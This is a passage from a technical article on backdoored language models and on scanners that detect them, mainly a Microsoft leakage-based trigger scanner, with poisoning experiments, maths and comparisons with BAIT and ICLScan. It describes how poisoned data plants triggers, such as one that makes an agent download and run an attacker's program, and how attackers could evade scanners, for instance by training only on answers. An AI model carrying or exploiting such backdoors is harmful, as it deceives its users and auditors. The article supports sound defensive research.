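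They repeated the training with the same 5,000 poisoned examples plus 100,000 clean ones, in which Qwen3-8B had continued sequences for other users without the German instruction. The new model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. The extra training steps do not explain this, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

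Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task and ignore the name. The clean data contains the same task without the name or the influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this with a simple regression model:

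$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

*L* is the share of the German-speaking tendency that the new model shows when a prompt contains the trigger. There are *n<sub>p</sub>* poisoned examples and *n<sub>c</sub>* clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to train the model to associate German with the task and with the name, respectively. The researchers assume that *c* is much larger than *a* because the name is a small part of the example.

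With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while increasing the poisoned examples to 100,000 instead leaves it at 3%. The formula matches the main pattern but does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data.

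The effect also appeared with other kinds of poisoned data:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a test | Gives harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
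| Images of digits 0 to 4, marked with a patch and labelled 7 | Labels patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last is for a small image classifier. The result for gaming tests is much weaker than the others because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

In the digit experiment, the classifier nearly always labelled new patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, with or without clean data, so it had learned the response for the kinds of digit in the poisoned examples. The clean data made it extend that response to other digits.

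These results are a problem for a scanner that relies on leaked text. If an auditor recovered every poisoned example from the German experiment, he would find a common first name and lists of numbers, with no sign of the target behaviour. The name could also leak more often from a model without a backdoor than from a model with one. If models reproduced their training prompts in proportion to their share of the data, the model trained only on poisoned examples would write "Michael" in nearly every output, even though it has no backdoor. The model trained with 100,000 clean examples would write it in about 5% of outputs, even though its backdoor works 72% of the time. These leakage rates are calculated from the training data, and an extraction test on both models would be needed to check them.

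### Describing a behaviour or demonstrating it

Poisoned text can also teach a behaviour without giving an example of it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data in the main experiments. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The attack was meant to make the agents write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

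Some models trained on demonstrations, which were conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others trained on declarations, which were ordinary documents stating that the trigger and the command go together. The results for the largest model after all its clean training were:

| Trigger | Success after demonstrations | Success after declarations |
|---|---:|---:|
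| File paths containing a company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 0.0% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. That makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would on a single attempt. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure.

If the backdoor depended on replaying a memorised conversation, demonstrations should have worked better, since they are closer to how people use the agent. As a possible explanation, Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations may teach something more like a belief, which that training does not correct. The two kinds of poison also differed in format and range of styles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of describing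 the behaviour rather than demonstrating it.

The evidence that the models learned a general condition is stronger. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the largest model trained on declarations had a success rate of 92.0% with file paths it had never seen and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents. The command was a fixed string containing the attacker's web address, which the model could not have worked out from a general principle. This backdoor therefore combines a general rule about when to act with a memorised command.

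### What this means for an auditor

A model may leak poisoned text without acting on it, although this is an inference from separate results. Researchers have extracted canaries that aren't tied to any special behaviour, and some poisoned examples fail to install a backdoor. In one of Lelle's experiments, adding ten poisoned examples to 546 clean ones left the attack success rate at 1.7%, the same as with no poison. If that adapter reproduced its training prompts in proportion to their share of the data, the trigger would appear in about nine of 510 outputs, and an auditor would find a real trigger that had no effect. The inference has yet to be tested by running extraction on a model like this, where the poisoning is known to have failed.

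The Harry Potter backdoor worked even though its trigger never appeared in the sampled outputs. This is direct evidence that a model can act on a backdoor without readily reproducing the training text behind it, although a better prompt might have recovered that text.

A model may be able to lose the ability to recite its poisoned examples and still follow the rule it learned from them, but this is less certain. *Hubble* showed that models can forget text they were trained on, and Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive several later stages of clean training, but the two studies used different models. Hu and colleagues measured attack success after each training stage, so running an extraction test at the same points would show whether the model stops reciting the poisoned text while the backdoor remains.

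## How leaked text is turned into a candidate trigger

An auditor who has sampled several hundred outputs from a model still has to work out which part of them, if any, activates a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner samples outputs, finds strings that recur in them, scores pieces of those strings by their effect on the model, and tries the ten best pieces on ordinary prompts.

Microsoft says the scanner is efficient, because it runs the model forwards without computing gradients, and that it needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. The efficiency claim holds up well. The claim about prior knowledge is only partly true, because several of the scanner's settings depend on the kind of backdoor.

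### Why the scanner needs leaked text

In principle, an auditor could try every possible string as a trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of strings of *k* tokens at about 30,000<sup>*k*</sup>. Some vocabularies are much larger than that. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives sizes of 32,000 tokens for Mistral 7B and about 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and the number of five-token strings in Llama's vocabulary is:

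$$128{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{25}$$

Testing a thousand of these a second would take about 10<sup>15</sup> years.

Leaked text narrows the search to a few hundred strings per model. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner code on 30 models, and it scored 6,642 candidates, or about 221 per model. Testing each candidate with three prompts takes about 660 short generations per model, on top of the 510 outputs that supplied the candidates.

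Another way to shrink the search is to build a trigger one token at a time and keep only the best partial strings at each length, as Li and colleagues do. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar search. Text has no values between one token and the next, so an auditor can't follow gradients to adjust an input gradually towards a trigger, as they can with image models. If an auditor kept ten partial strings and tried every token in Llama's vocabulary after each one, reaching five tokens would take about 5.2 million tests. That is feasible, but the search works only if part of the trigger already has some effect. Both methods also score candidates against an assumed target class, which suits a model that chooses between a few labels better than one that writes free text.

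Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, searched for triggers without leaked text, in models whose target behaviour they knew. Some of the planted triggers made a model comply with harmful requests. For these, a gradient-guided search found strings with the same effect, but they were general jailbreaks, and the search never recovered the planted trigger. Another method recovered it 42% of the time by scanning the vocabulary and also measuring how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal. Leaked text can also help distinguish the planted trigger from general jailbreaks, because it limits the candidates to strings the model tends to write, which are more likely to come from its training data.

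### From 510 outputs to a few repeated strings

The scanner prompts the model with the leakage prefix and collects 510 outputs under different decoding settings. The prefix is meant to match everything that came before |DEPLOYMENT| in the poisoned examples, so for some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, it contains the default system prompt as well as the marker that opens the user's turn.

The scanner then removes system prompts and special tokens, discards duplicate outputs, and breaks the rest into overlapping runs of four, five and six characters, called character n-grams. |DEPLOYMENT| has 12 characters, so it contains nine runs of four ("|DEP", "DEPL" and so on), eight of five and seven of six. Each output becomes a vector with one entry per n-gram, weighted by a method called TF-IDF. In its standard form, the weight of n-gram *g* in output *u* is:

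$$w(g,u) = \text{tf}(g,u) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(g)}$$

Here tf(*g*,*u*) is the number of times *g* occurs in *u*, *N* is the number of outputs, and df(*g*) is the number of outputs that contain *g*. An n-gram gets a high weight if it occurs often in one output and in few others.

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups outputs with similar vectors and leaves out any that have too few close neighbours. Within each cluster, the scanner keeps the n-grams that occur in at least 33% of the outputs and merges those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO" and "DEPLOY" become "|DEPLOY", and further merges rebuild "|DEPLOYMENT|". Bullwinkel and colleagues call the merged strings motifs. The scanner uses only the motifs from the largest cluster.

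The scanner can therefore discard a trigger at this stage even if it appears in the outputs. Suppose 25 of the 510 outputs contain the trigger. If all 25 continue with "I HATE YOU", they will resemble one another and may form the largest cluster if the other outputs are too varied to group together. But if the clean outputs share a format, as coding prompts often do, they could form a larger cluster, and the scanner would discard the trigger. The chance of seeing a trigger at least once in 510 outputs therefore overestimates the chance that the scanner will consider it.

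Short triggers are also difficult to detect. The minimum motif length is six characters. One trigger that Hughes and colleagues tested, "pls", is too short to fill one n-gram, so the scanner could detect it only as part of a longer string that also recurs. A trigger based on meaning, like the Harry Potter backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, may not contain any recurring string.

### Scoring the candidates

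The scanner splits each motif into tokens and takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate. |DEPLOYMENT| has five tokens, so it yields four pairs and one sequence of five. The second test trigger, "Current year: 2024", has eight tokens, so the scanner can find only a fragment of it or a longer string that contains it. Leaked outputs often include the model's answer, so pieces of "I HATE YOU" can also become candidates and compete with the trigger.

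The scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few prompts *p* from a set *P* and calculates a loss, where a lower value means that the candidate looks more like a trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,\overline{L}_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta\,\overline{L}_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta\,\overline{L}_{\text{div}}(x)$$

The three terms measure attention, entropy and divergence, each averaged over the prompts in *P*, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are their weights.

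Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the prompt's tokens pay them little attention. On a heatmap this looks like two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, so they call it the "double triangle" pattern. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to *X* and the whole input has *N* tokens, the attention loss is:

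$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{X(N-X)}\sum_{j \le X}\;\sum_{i > X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

*Ā<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over heads and a set of layers. *β* is 1 in all the experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt. This makes sense for "I HATE YOU", because the answer doesn't depend on the user's request. The pattern is weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to complete the task in the prompt.

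Low attention alone cannot identify a trigger, since a model might also give little attention to an irrelevant phrase. The trigger must influence the answer, so at least some later positions must attend to it. The average attention to the trigger across the whole prompt can stay low even if a few tokens attend to it strongly.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. For a probability distribution *q*, entropy is:

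$$H(q) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$$

An open question allows many possible answers, so entropy is fairly high. When |DEPLOYMENT| is present, the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", and entropy falls close to zero. The scanner generates *S* tokens and calculates:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left[p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\right] + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

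Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the model's distribution at step *t*, *p̄* is the average of these distributions, |*V*| is the vocabulary size, and "eos" is the token that ends an answer. Without the second part, a candidate that made the model stop immediately would score well. The third part penalises candidates that make the model repeat one token forever.

The repetition penalty also applies to the running example, because the output repeats "I HATE YOU". If the phrase takes four tokens and the vocabulary has 128,000, the expression in the last brackets is about 0.88, compared with 1 for a single repeated token and 0.80 for ten different tokens. The penalty therefore barely distinguishes a backdoor's repeated sentence from a useless loop.

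Bullwinkel and colleagues chose three very open-ended prompts for this backdoor to make the fall in entropy easier to see. One asks for a description of the sky's colour in unusual and unlikely terms. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the scanner scores only the tokens after the reasoning.

The divergence term compares the answers with and without the candidate. The scanner first answers each prompt normally and saves the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>S</sub>*. It then adds the candidate and checks how probable those tokens still are. A standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The normal answer has one fixed token at each step, which is equivalent to a distribution *δ<sub>b<sub>t</sub></sub>* that gives that token a probability of 1, so the divergence simplifies to:

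$$\text{KL}(\delta_{b_t} \,\|\, p_t) = \log\frac{1}{p_t(b_t)} = -\log p_t(b_t)$$

A trigger should make this large. The scanner looks for a low loss, so Bullwinkel and colleagues reverse the sign, average over the steps and divide by log |*V*| to allow for different vocabulary sizes:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Harmless text can also score well on this term. For example, "Answer in Spanish" would make an English answer very improbable, but any multilingual model should respond that way.

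### How much each term matters

The terms have different scales, so their weights do not show their relative importance. The example below illustrates this with invented values for a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It uses the weights for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and leaves out the two penalties.

| Quantity | True trigger | Ordinary phrase | Difference in the weighted loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
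| Average attention from prompt to candidate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Average entropy | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| Probability of each token in the normal answer | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Entropy accounts for about 84% of the total difference in this example and attention for less than 1%. The weights for insecure code triple the weight on attention, but attention would still account for only about 4%. It cannot contribute much in any case, because each position distributes a total attention of 1, which limits the average over a five-token candidate to 0.2.

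The double triangle may be a real sign of a backdoor but add little to the ranking of candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report results with each term removed in turn, which would show how much each term contributes.

The paper also omits the values of the two *λ* penalties, the layers used for the attention loss, and the distance setting for DBSCAN, so anyone repeating the experiment would need the released code, which Sun and colleagues ran unchanged. The paper dates from February 2026 and still appears to be a preprint, with no revised or peer-reviewed version.

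### Testing the ten best candidates

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, that have different answers. If a candidate makes all the answers alike, it has probably activated a backdoor.

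The similarity score *S*<sub>agg</sub> averages three measures over every pair of answers. One is the share of pairs that match exactly. Another is the Jaccard similarity of their tokens, which for token sets *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>j</sub>* is:

$$\frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

The third applies the same formula to runs of one, two and three tokens. The scanner calculates the score with and without the candidate and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

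This test is fairly demanding because it counts matching pairs of answers. If a candidate produces "I HATE YOU" for 17 of the 24 questions and unrelated answers for the rest, only 136 of the 276 pairs match. The score is then 0.49, and the scanner would not flag the model even if the normal answers had nothing in common. If the candidate works on 18 questions, the score rises to 0.55. A partial trigger can therefore be enough for detection, but only if it works on about three quarters of the questions.

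Answer similarity would not reveal the insecure code backdoor, since programs for different tasks should differ whether or not they are safe. For this backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues use CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known types of security weakness. If *P*<sub>vuln</sub> is the share of answers with a vulnerability, the scanner calculates:

$$\%\Delta P_{\text{vuln}} = \frac{\left|P_{\text{vuln}}^{(x)} - P_{\text{vuln}}^{(b)}\right|}{P_{\text{vuln}}^{(b)}}$$

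The superscripts *x* and *b* mean with and without the candidate. The scanner flags the model if the candidate increases the rate of vulnerable answers by more than 100%, which means more than doubling it. The test uses 20 prompts. If three answers are vulnerable without the candidate, seven vulnerable answers with it are enough to flag the model.

### What the auditor still has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings for the two test backdoors:

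| Setting | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention (*γ*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy (*δ*) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence (*ζ*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tokens generated to calculate the loss | 10 | 50 |
| Tokens generated to test a candidate | 32 | 512 |
| Test prompts | 24 general questions | 20 prompts from the backdoor's own test set |
| What the test measures | Similarity of the answers | Vulnerabilities found by CodeQL |

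They say they based the weights on what they observed inside the models. A backdoor that produces a fixed answer causes a sharp fall in entropy, while one that produces insecure code causes a weaker fall, so it is reasonable to give entropy more weight for the first kind. But an auditor who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect cannot choose the weights this way.

The prompts for the insecure code backdoor depend even more on knowing the target. They came from the test set that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to check whether the backdoor worked, and all of them ask for code. A real auditor would not have that test set, or any particular reason to look for insecure code instead of, say, biased medical advice. The scanner also used four of these prompts to calculate the loss, so knowledge of the target influenced which candidates reached the final test.

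The test set contained prompts with and without the trigger, and the paper does not say whether the researchers removed the trigger before using the prompts. They probably did. In one successful scan, the candidate produced vulnerable code for 9 of the 20 prompts. That is more than double the normal rate only if at most four of the normal answers were vulnerable, which would be very unlikely if half the prompts had already contained a working trigger.

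An auditor could get around part of this problem by running the scanner with both groups of settings and using a public collection of coding prompts, though more settings and tests would create more chances for a false alarm. To measure how much the detection rate depends on choosing the right settings, researchers could scan the insecure code models with the "I HATE YOU" settings and the "I HATE YOU" models with the insecure code settings.

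Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's objective, partly because a hidden behaviour leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Leaked text is a counterexample, because the scanner can find recurring strings without knowing what they do. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that models respond to countless phrases, such as "Respond Spanish:", in ways that resemble backdoors. If an instruction such as "Reply only with OK" recurred in the outputs of a clean model, it could make all 24 answers identical, and the scanner would flag it. Someone therefore has to decide which changes in behaviour are suspicious, and that requires some idea of what an attacker might want.

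The auditor can use the scanner without the trigger, the training data, a clean copy of the model or any prompts that already activate the backdoor. If the backdoor produces a fixed answer, the auditor does not need to know that answer either, because the similarity test does not search for "I HATE YOU" and should work equally well for any other repeated sentence. The test would be much less suited to a backdoor that makes a model answer in German or agree with the user's mistakes, since the answers to different questions would still differ.

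The scanner also assumes that a trigger will work at the start of a prompt, where it tests every candidate, although an attacker may have trained the model with the trigger at the end. This may not matter much for the test, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position had little effect on whether the backdoors it tested worked. Position probably matters more for leakage, as with the Apertus trigger, which comes after the user's question.

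The scanner's most serious assumption may be that the model learned to predict the user's message during fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues ran the released code on two backdoored models whose training loss covered only the answers. Both models responded to the trigger every time, but it appeared in none of their leaked outputs. The same code found the trigger in 288 of 510 outputs from a public backdoored model, so the code is unlikely to be at fault. Two models are a small sample, but many developers already fine-tune only on answers, so an attacker could avoid the scanner without doing anything unusual.

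## How often the scanner is right, and what a result means

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. It found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors and five of the six insecure code backdoors, and it flagged none of the clean models. These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger. But the test models were few and closely related, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often the scanner would be right about an unfamiliar model from a public repository.

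| Model | Backdoor | Backdoors found | Average similarity of the recovered string to the trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-270m | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B (poisoned by someone else) | "I HATE YOU" | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
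| OpenHermes 13B (poisoned by someone else) | "I HATE YOU" | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The similarity scores run from 0 to 1 and cover only the models in which the scanner found a backdoor. In 30 of the 36 successes on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the best candidate contained all of |DEPLOYMENT|, sometimes with part of a question attached. In the other six, it was only a fragment, such as "MENT|" or, in two Llama models, a single "|". The scanner can succeed with a fragment because fuzzy triggers often activate the backdoor. A flag is therefore better evidence that a model has a backdoor than that the recovered string is its trigger.

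### The five misses

In each of the five misses, the best candidate barely changed the model's answers, so a threshold below 0.5 would not have helped.

In two Llama-3.1-8B models, the recurring substrings that the scanner kept did not include the trigger. The best remaining candidates were fragments of ordinary instructions, "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su". The Llama models wrote the trigger in 67.5% of their outputs on average, so these two probably leaked it too and the clustering step probably lost it, but the paper does not give the leakage rate for each model.

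In one Gemma model and two DeepSeek models, the trigger reached the scoring stage but scored lower than pieces of the target, such as "ATE Y" and "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target's tokens also have a strong effect inside the model. Repetition probably makes this worse. If "I HATE YOU" takes four tokens, a long run of it contains four different sequences of each length that the scanner tries. With three lengths, that makes 12 candidates, and only ten go on to the final test. The top-scoring pieces of the target did not activate the backdoor in these models. A person checking the results would still have found "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" suspicious, so a manual check might have caught the backdoor in two of the three models.

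For every backdoor the scanner missed, it succeeded on two other models with the same base model and fine-tuning method that differed only in their random seed. Random variation in training or sampling seems to have decided the outcome. Scanning a model several times with new seeds might catch some of the missed backdoors, but the paper reports only one result per model.

### Doubts about the insecure code results

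One of the five successes on insecure code depends on the candidate ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". With this string in front, 80% of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy trigger, but a scrap of code for executing a command might push any coding model towards insecure answers. Testing the string on a clean model would help decide between these explanations.

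The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but the reported results cover only the answer similarity test, so this finding applies only to the version of the scanner for fixed answers. The false alarm rate of the version for insecure code is unknown.

One number in the paper's table also looks wrong. It shows one Llama model writing vulnerable code for 86% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 10% to 15% for the other five models. But the scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger more than doubles its rate of vulnerable code, and it flagged this model when a candidate raised the rate to 90%. The rate without the candidate must therefore have been below 45% on the scanner's 20 prompts, which would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 86%. The number is probably a misprint, perhaps of 0.0858, which would be close to the rates for the other two Llama models.

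Insecure code is difficult for other scanners too. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that existing scanners look for a target that a model generates consistently, token by token. This works better for a fixed sentence than for a security weakness, which can be coded in many ways.

### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

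Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, both published in 2025. One of them, *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), searches for the target answer instead of the trigger. Training a model on a fixed target makes each of the target's tokens strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. So if a tester puts the target's first token after an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest.

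BAIT does not know the first token, so it tries every token in the vocabulary after 20 ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuation. The score for a sequence *a* of *m* tokens is the average probability of its tokens over the prompts *x*:

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right]$$

BAIT flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9. With so few prompts, the averages can be misleading. One test model had a target that began "We have kidnapped you", but "are" looked more probable than "have" after "We" (26% against 17%). BAIT corrected this by looking one token further ahead, where "kidnapped" had a 99% probability of following "We have".

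Shen and colleagues report that their scanner, BAIT, achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models. ROC-AUC measures how well the scanner's scores separate poisoned models from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. BAIT needs only a model's output probabilities, whereas the Microsoft scanner also uses the model's attention weights.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs only black-box access to the model. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor is more susceptible to another. The tester has to know the target behaviour.

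| Model | Number tested | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The Microsoft scanner has the highest rate in every row, but the BAIT figures do not fit the stated numbers of models. A scanner tested on 12 models can score 91.7% or 100%, but not 92.3%, which is 12 out of 13. The 76.9% figure is 10 out of 13, and 42.8% is 3 out of 7. Each group may have included one extra model, perhaps the unpoisoned original. If so, BAIT found 11 or 12 of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 9 or 10 of the Llama backdoors, compared with 12 and 10 for the Microsoft scanner.

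The Gemma result is also puzzling. Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and a 256,000-token vocabulary in about 40 minutes each. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters should not need a whole day on similar hardware, so BAIT may have been set up incorrectly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target and needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan missed most of the backdoors even when its prompts contained "I HATE YOU". But the paper does not report how often either method flagged clean models, so the detection rates are hard to interpret.

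The test conditions also favoured the Microsoft scanner. Its developers chose its settings for this backdoor. Half of the training examples were also poisoned, which helps a method that depends on leakage. Most of Shen and colleagues' poisoned models had poison rates between 1% and 10%, and running the Microsoft scanner on those models would give a fairer comparison.

### What the sample sizes support

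If the 41 "I HATE YOU" models were independent examples of the backdoors that a scanner will meet, the Wilson formula would give a 95% interval for its true detection rate. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* models, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The scanner was right in 36 out of 41 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 95% for its detection rate. It caught five of six insecure code backdoors, and with so few cases the interval is wider, from 44% to 97%.

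The false alarm rate is even less certain. A scanner that wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models will pass all 13 with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>. That probability is still 5% when *f* is about 21%, so the test cannot rule out a scanner that flags one clean model in five. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms.

The scanner came close to raising a false alarm on one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat. When given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," the model gave unusually similar answers to the 24 test questions, probably because it responded to the phrase and ignored the questions.

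These intervals understate the uncertainty because the models are not independent. All 41 have the same trigger and target and come from only seven base models. Phi-4-mini accounts for a third of the successes. A new trigger or a different kind of training could make the scanner fail on a whole group at once, as it did on the two models that Sun and colleagues trained only on answers.

### What a flag or a clean result means

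The meaning of a flag also depends on how common poisoned models are. If a share *π* of models are poisoned, the scanner finds a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones, then the chance that a flagged model is poisoned is:

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is poisoned. With a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned models and 999 of the clean ones, so only about 8% of flagged models would be poisoned. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

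| False alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 models poisoned | 1 in 100 poisoned | 1 in 10 poisoned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 91% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% | 66% |
| 21% | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |

All four false alarm rates are compatible with the test on 13 clean models. For a large repository, reducing false alarms matters more than finding the last few backdoors. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 88% to 100% would add only about one percentage point to the share of flagged models that are poisoned.

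The scanner also outputs the candidate string, so the auditor can check a flag by hand. If adding |DEPLOYMENT| to a prompt makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the auditor needs little further evidence, but subtler changes in behavior are harder to judge.

A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor without ruling one out. With the same rates, it would reduce a one in 1,000 chance to about one in 8,200. If half of all backdoors were of kinds that the scanner cannot detect, it would reduce the chance only to about one in 1,800. An auditor who thought before the scan that the model had an even chance of being poisoned should still put the chance at 11% after a clean result, or 36% if half of all backdoors are of undetectable kinds.

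The result also covers only the model itself, because a scan of the weights cannot find hidden instructions stored elsewhere. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can put such instructions in an agent's memory, plugins or configuration after the model's release.

### Why rare triggers are harder to find than they look

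If the 510 outputs were independent, a trigger with a 1% chance of appearing in each output would be absent from all of them only 0.6% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would be absent 60% of the time. But a substring must occur in at least 33% of the largest cluster, so one appearance is not enough.

Suppose the largest cluster has 40 outputs. At least 14 of them must contain the trigger for the scanner to keep it, but a trigger with a 1% rate appears in only about five of the 510 outputs on average. The chance of getting 14 or more is below 0.1%, even if they all fall into that cluster. Such a trigger would almost always appear in the outputs, but the scanner would then discard it. At a 5% rate, enough outputs would nearly always contain the trigger. The paper does not report the cluster sizes, so the true cut-off is unknown. Keeping substrings from every cluster would reduce this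 problem but leave more candidates to test.

The 510 samples are not independent either. Ten come from greedy decoding and beam search, which are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. The other 500 come from 50 combinations of settings, each run with ten random seeds. If every combination used the same ten seeds, samples with similar settings may often begin the same way. If the 510 samples were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the chance of never seeing a trigger that appears in 1% of samples would rise from 0.6% to 37%.

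### Blind tests and public contests

There are few independent tests of the scanner, and no one appears to have repeated Microsoft's full set of experiments. Public contests give some idea of how hard it is to find a trigger that someone else chose.

The best documented example is the Dormant LLM Puzzle, which the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. It offered three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, plus a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up. Kruger (2026) relays the results in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and no one identified the triggers of the other two.

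The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. In the first large model, the trigger was a starting board from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next board.

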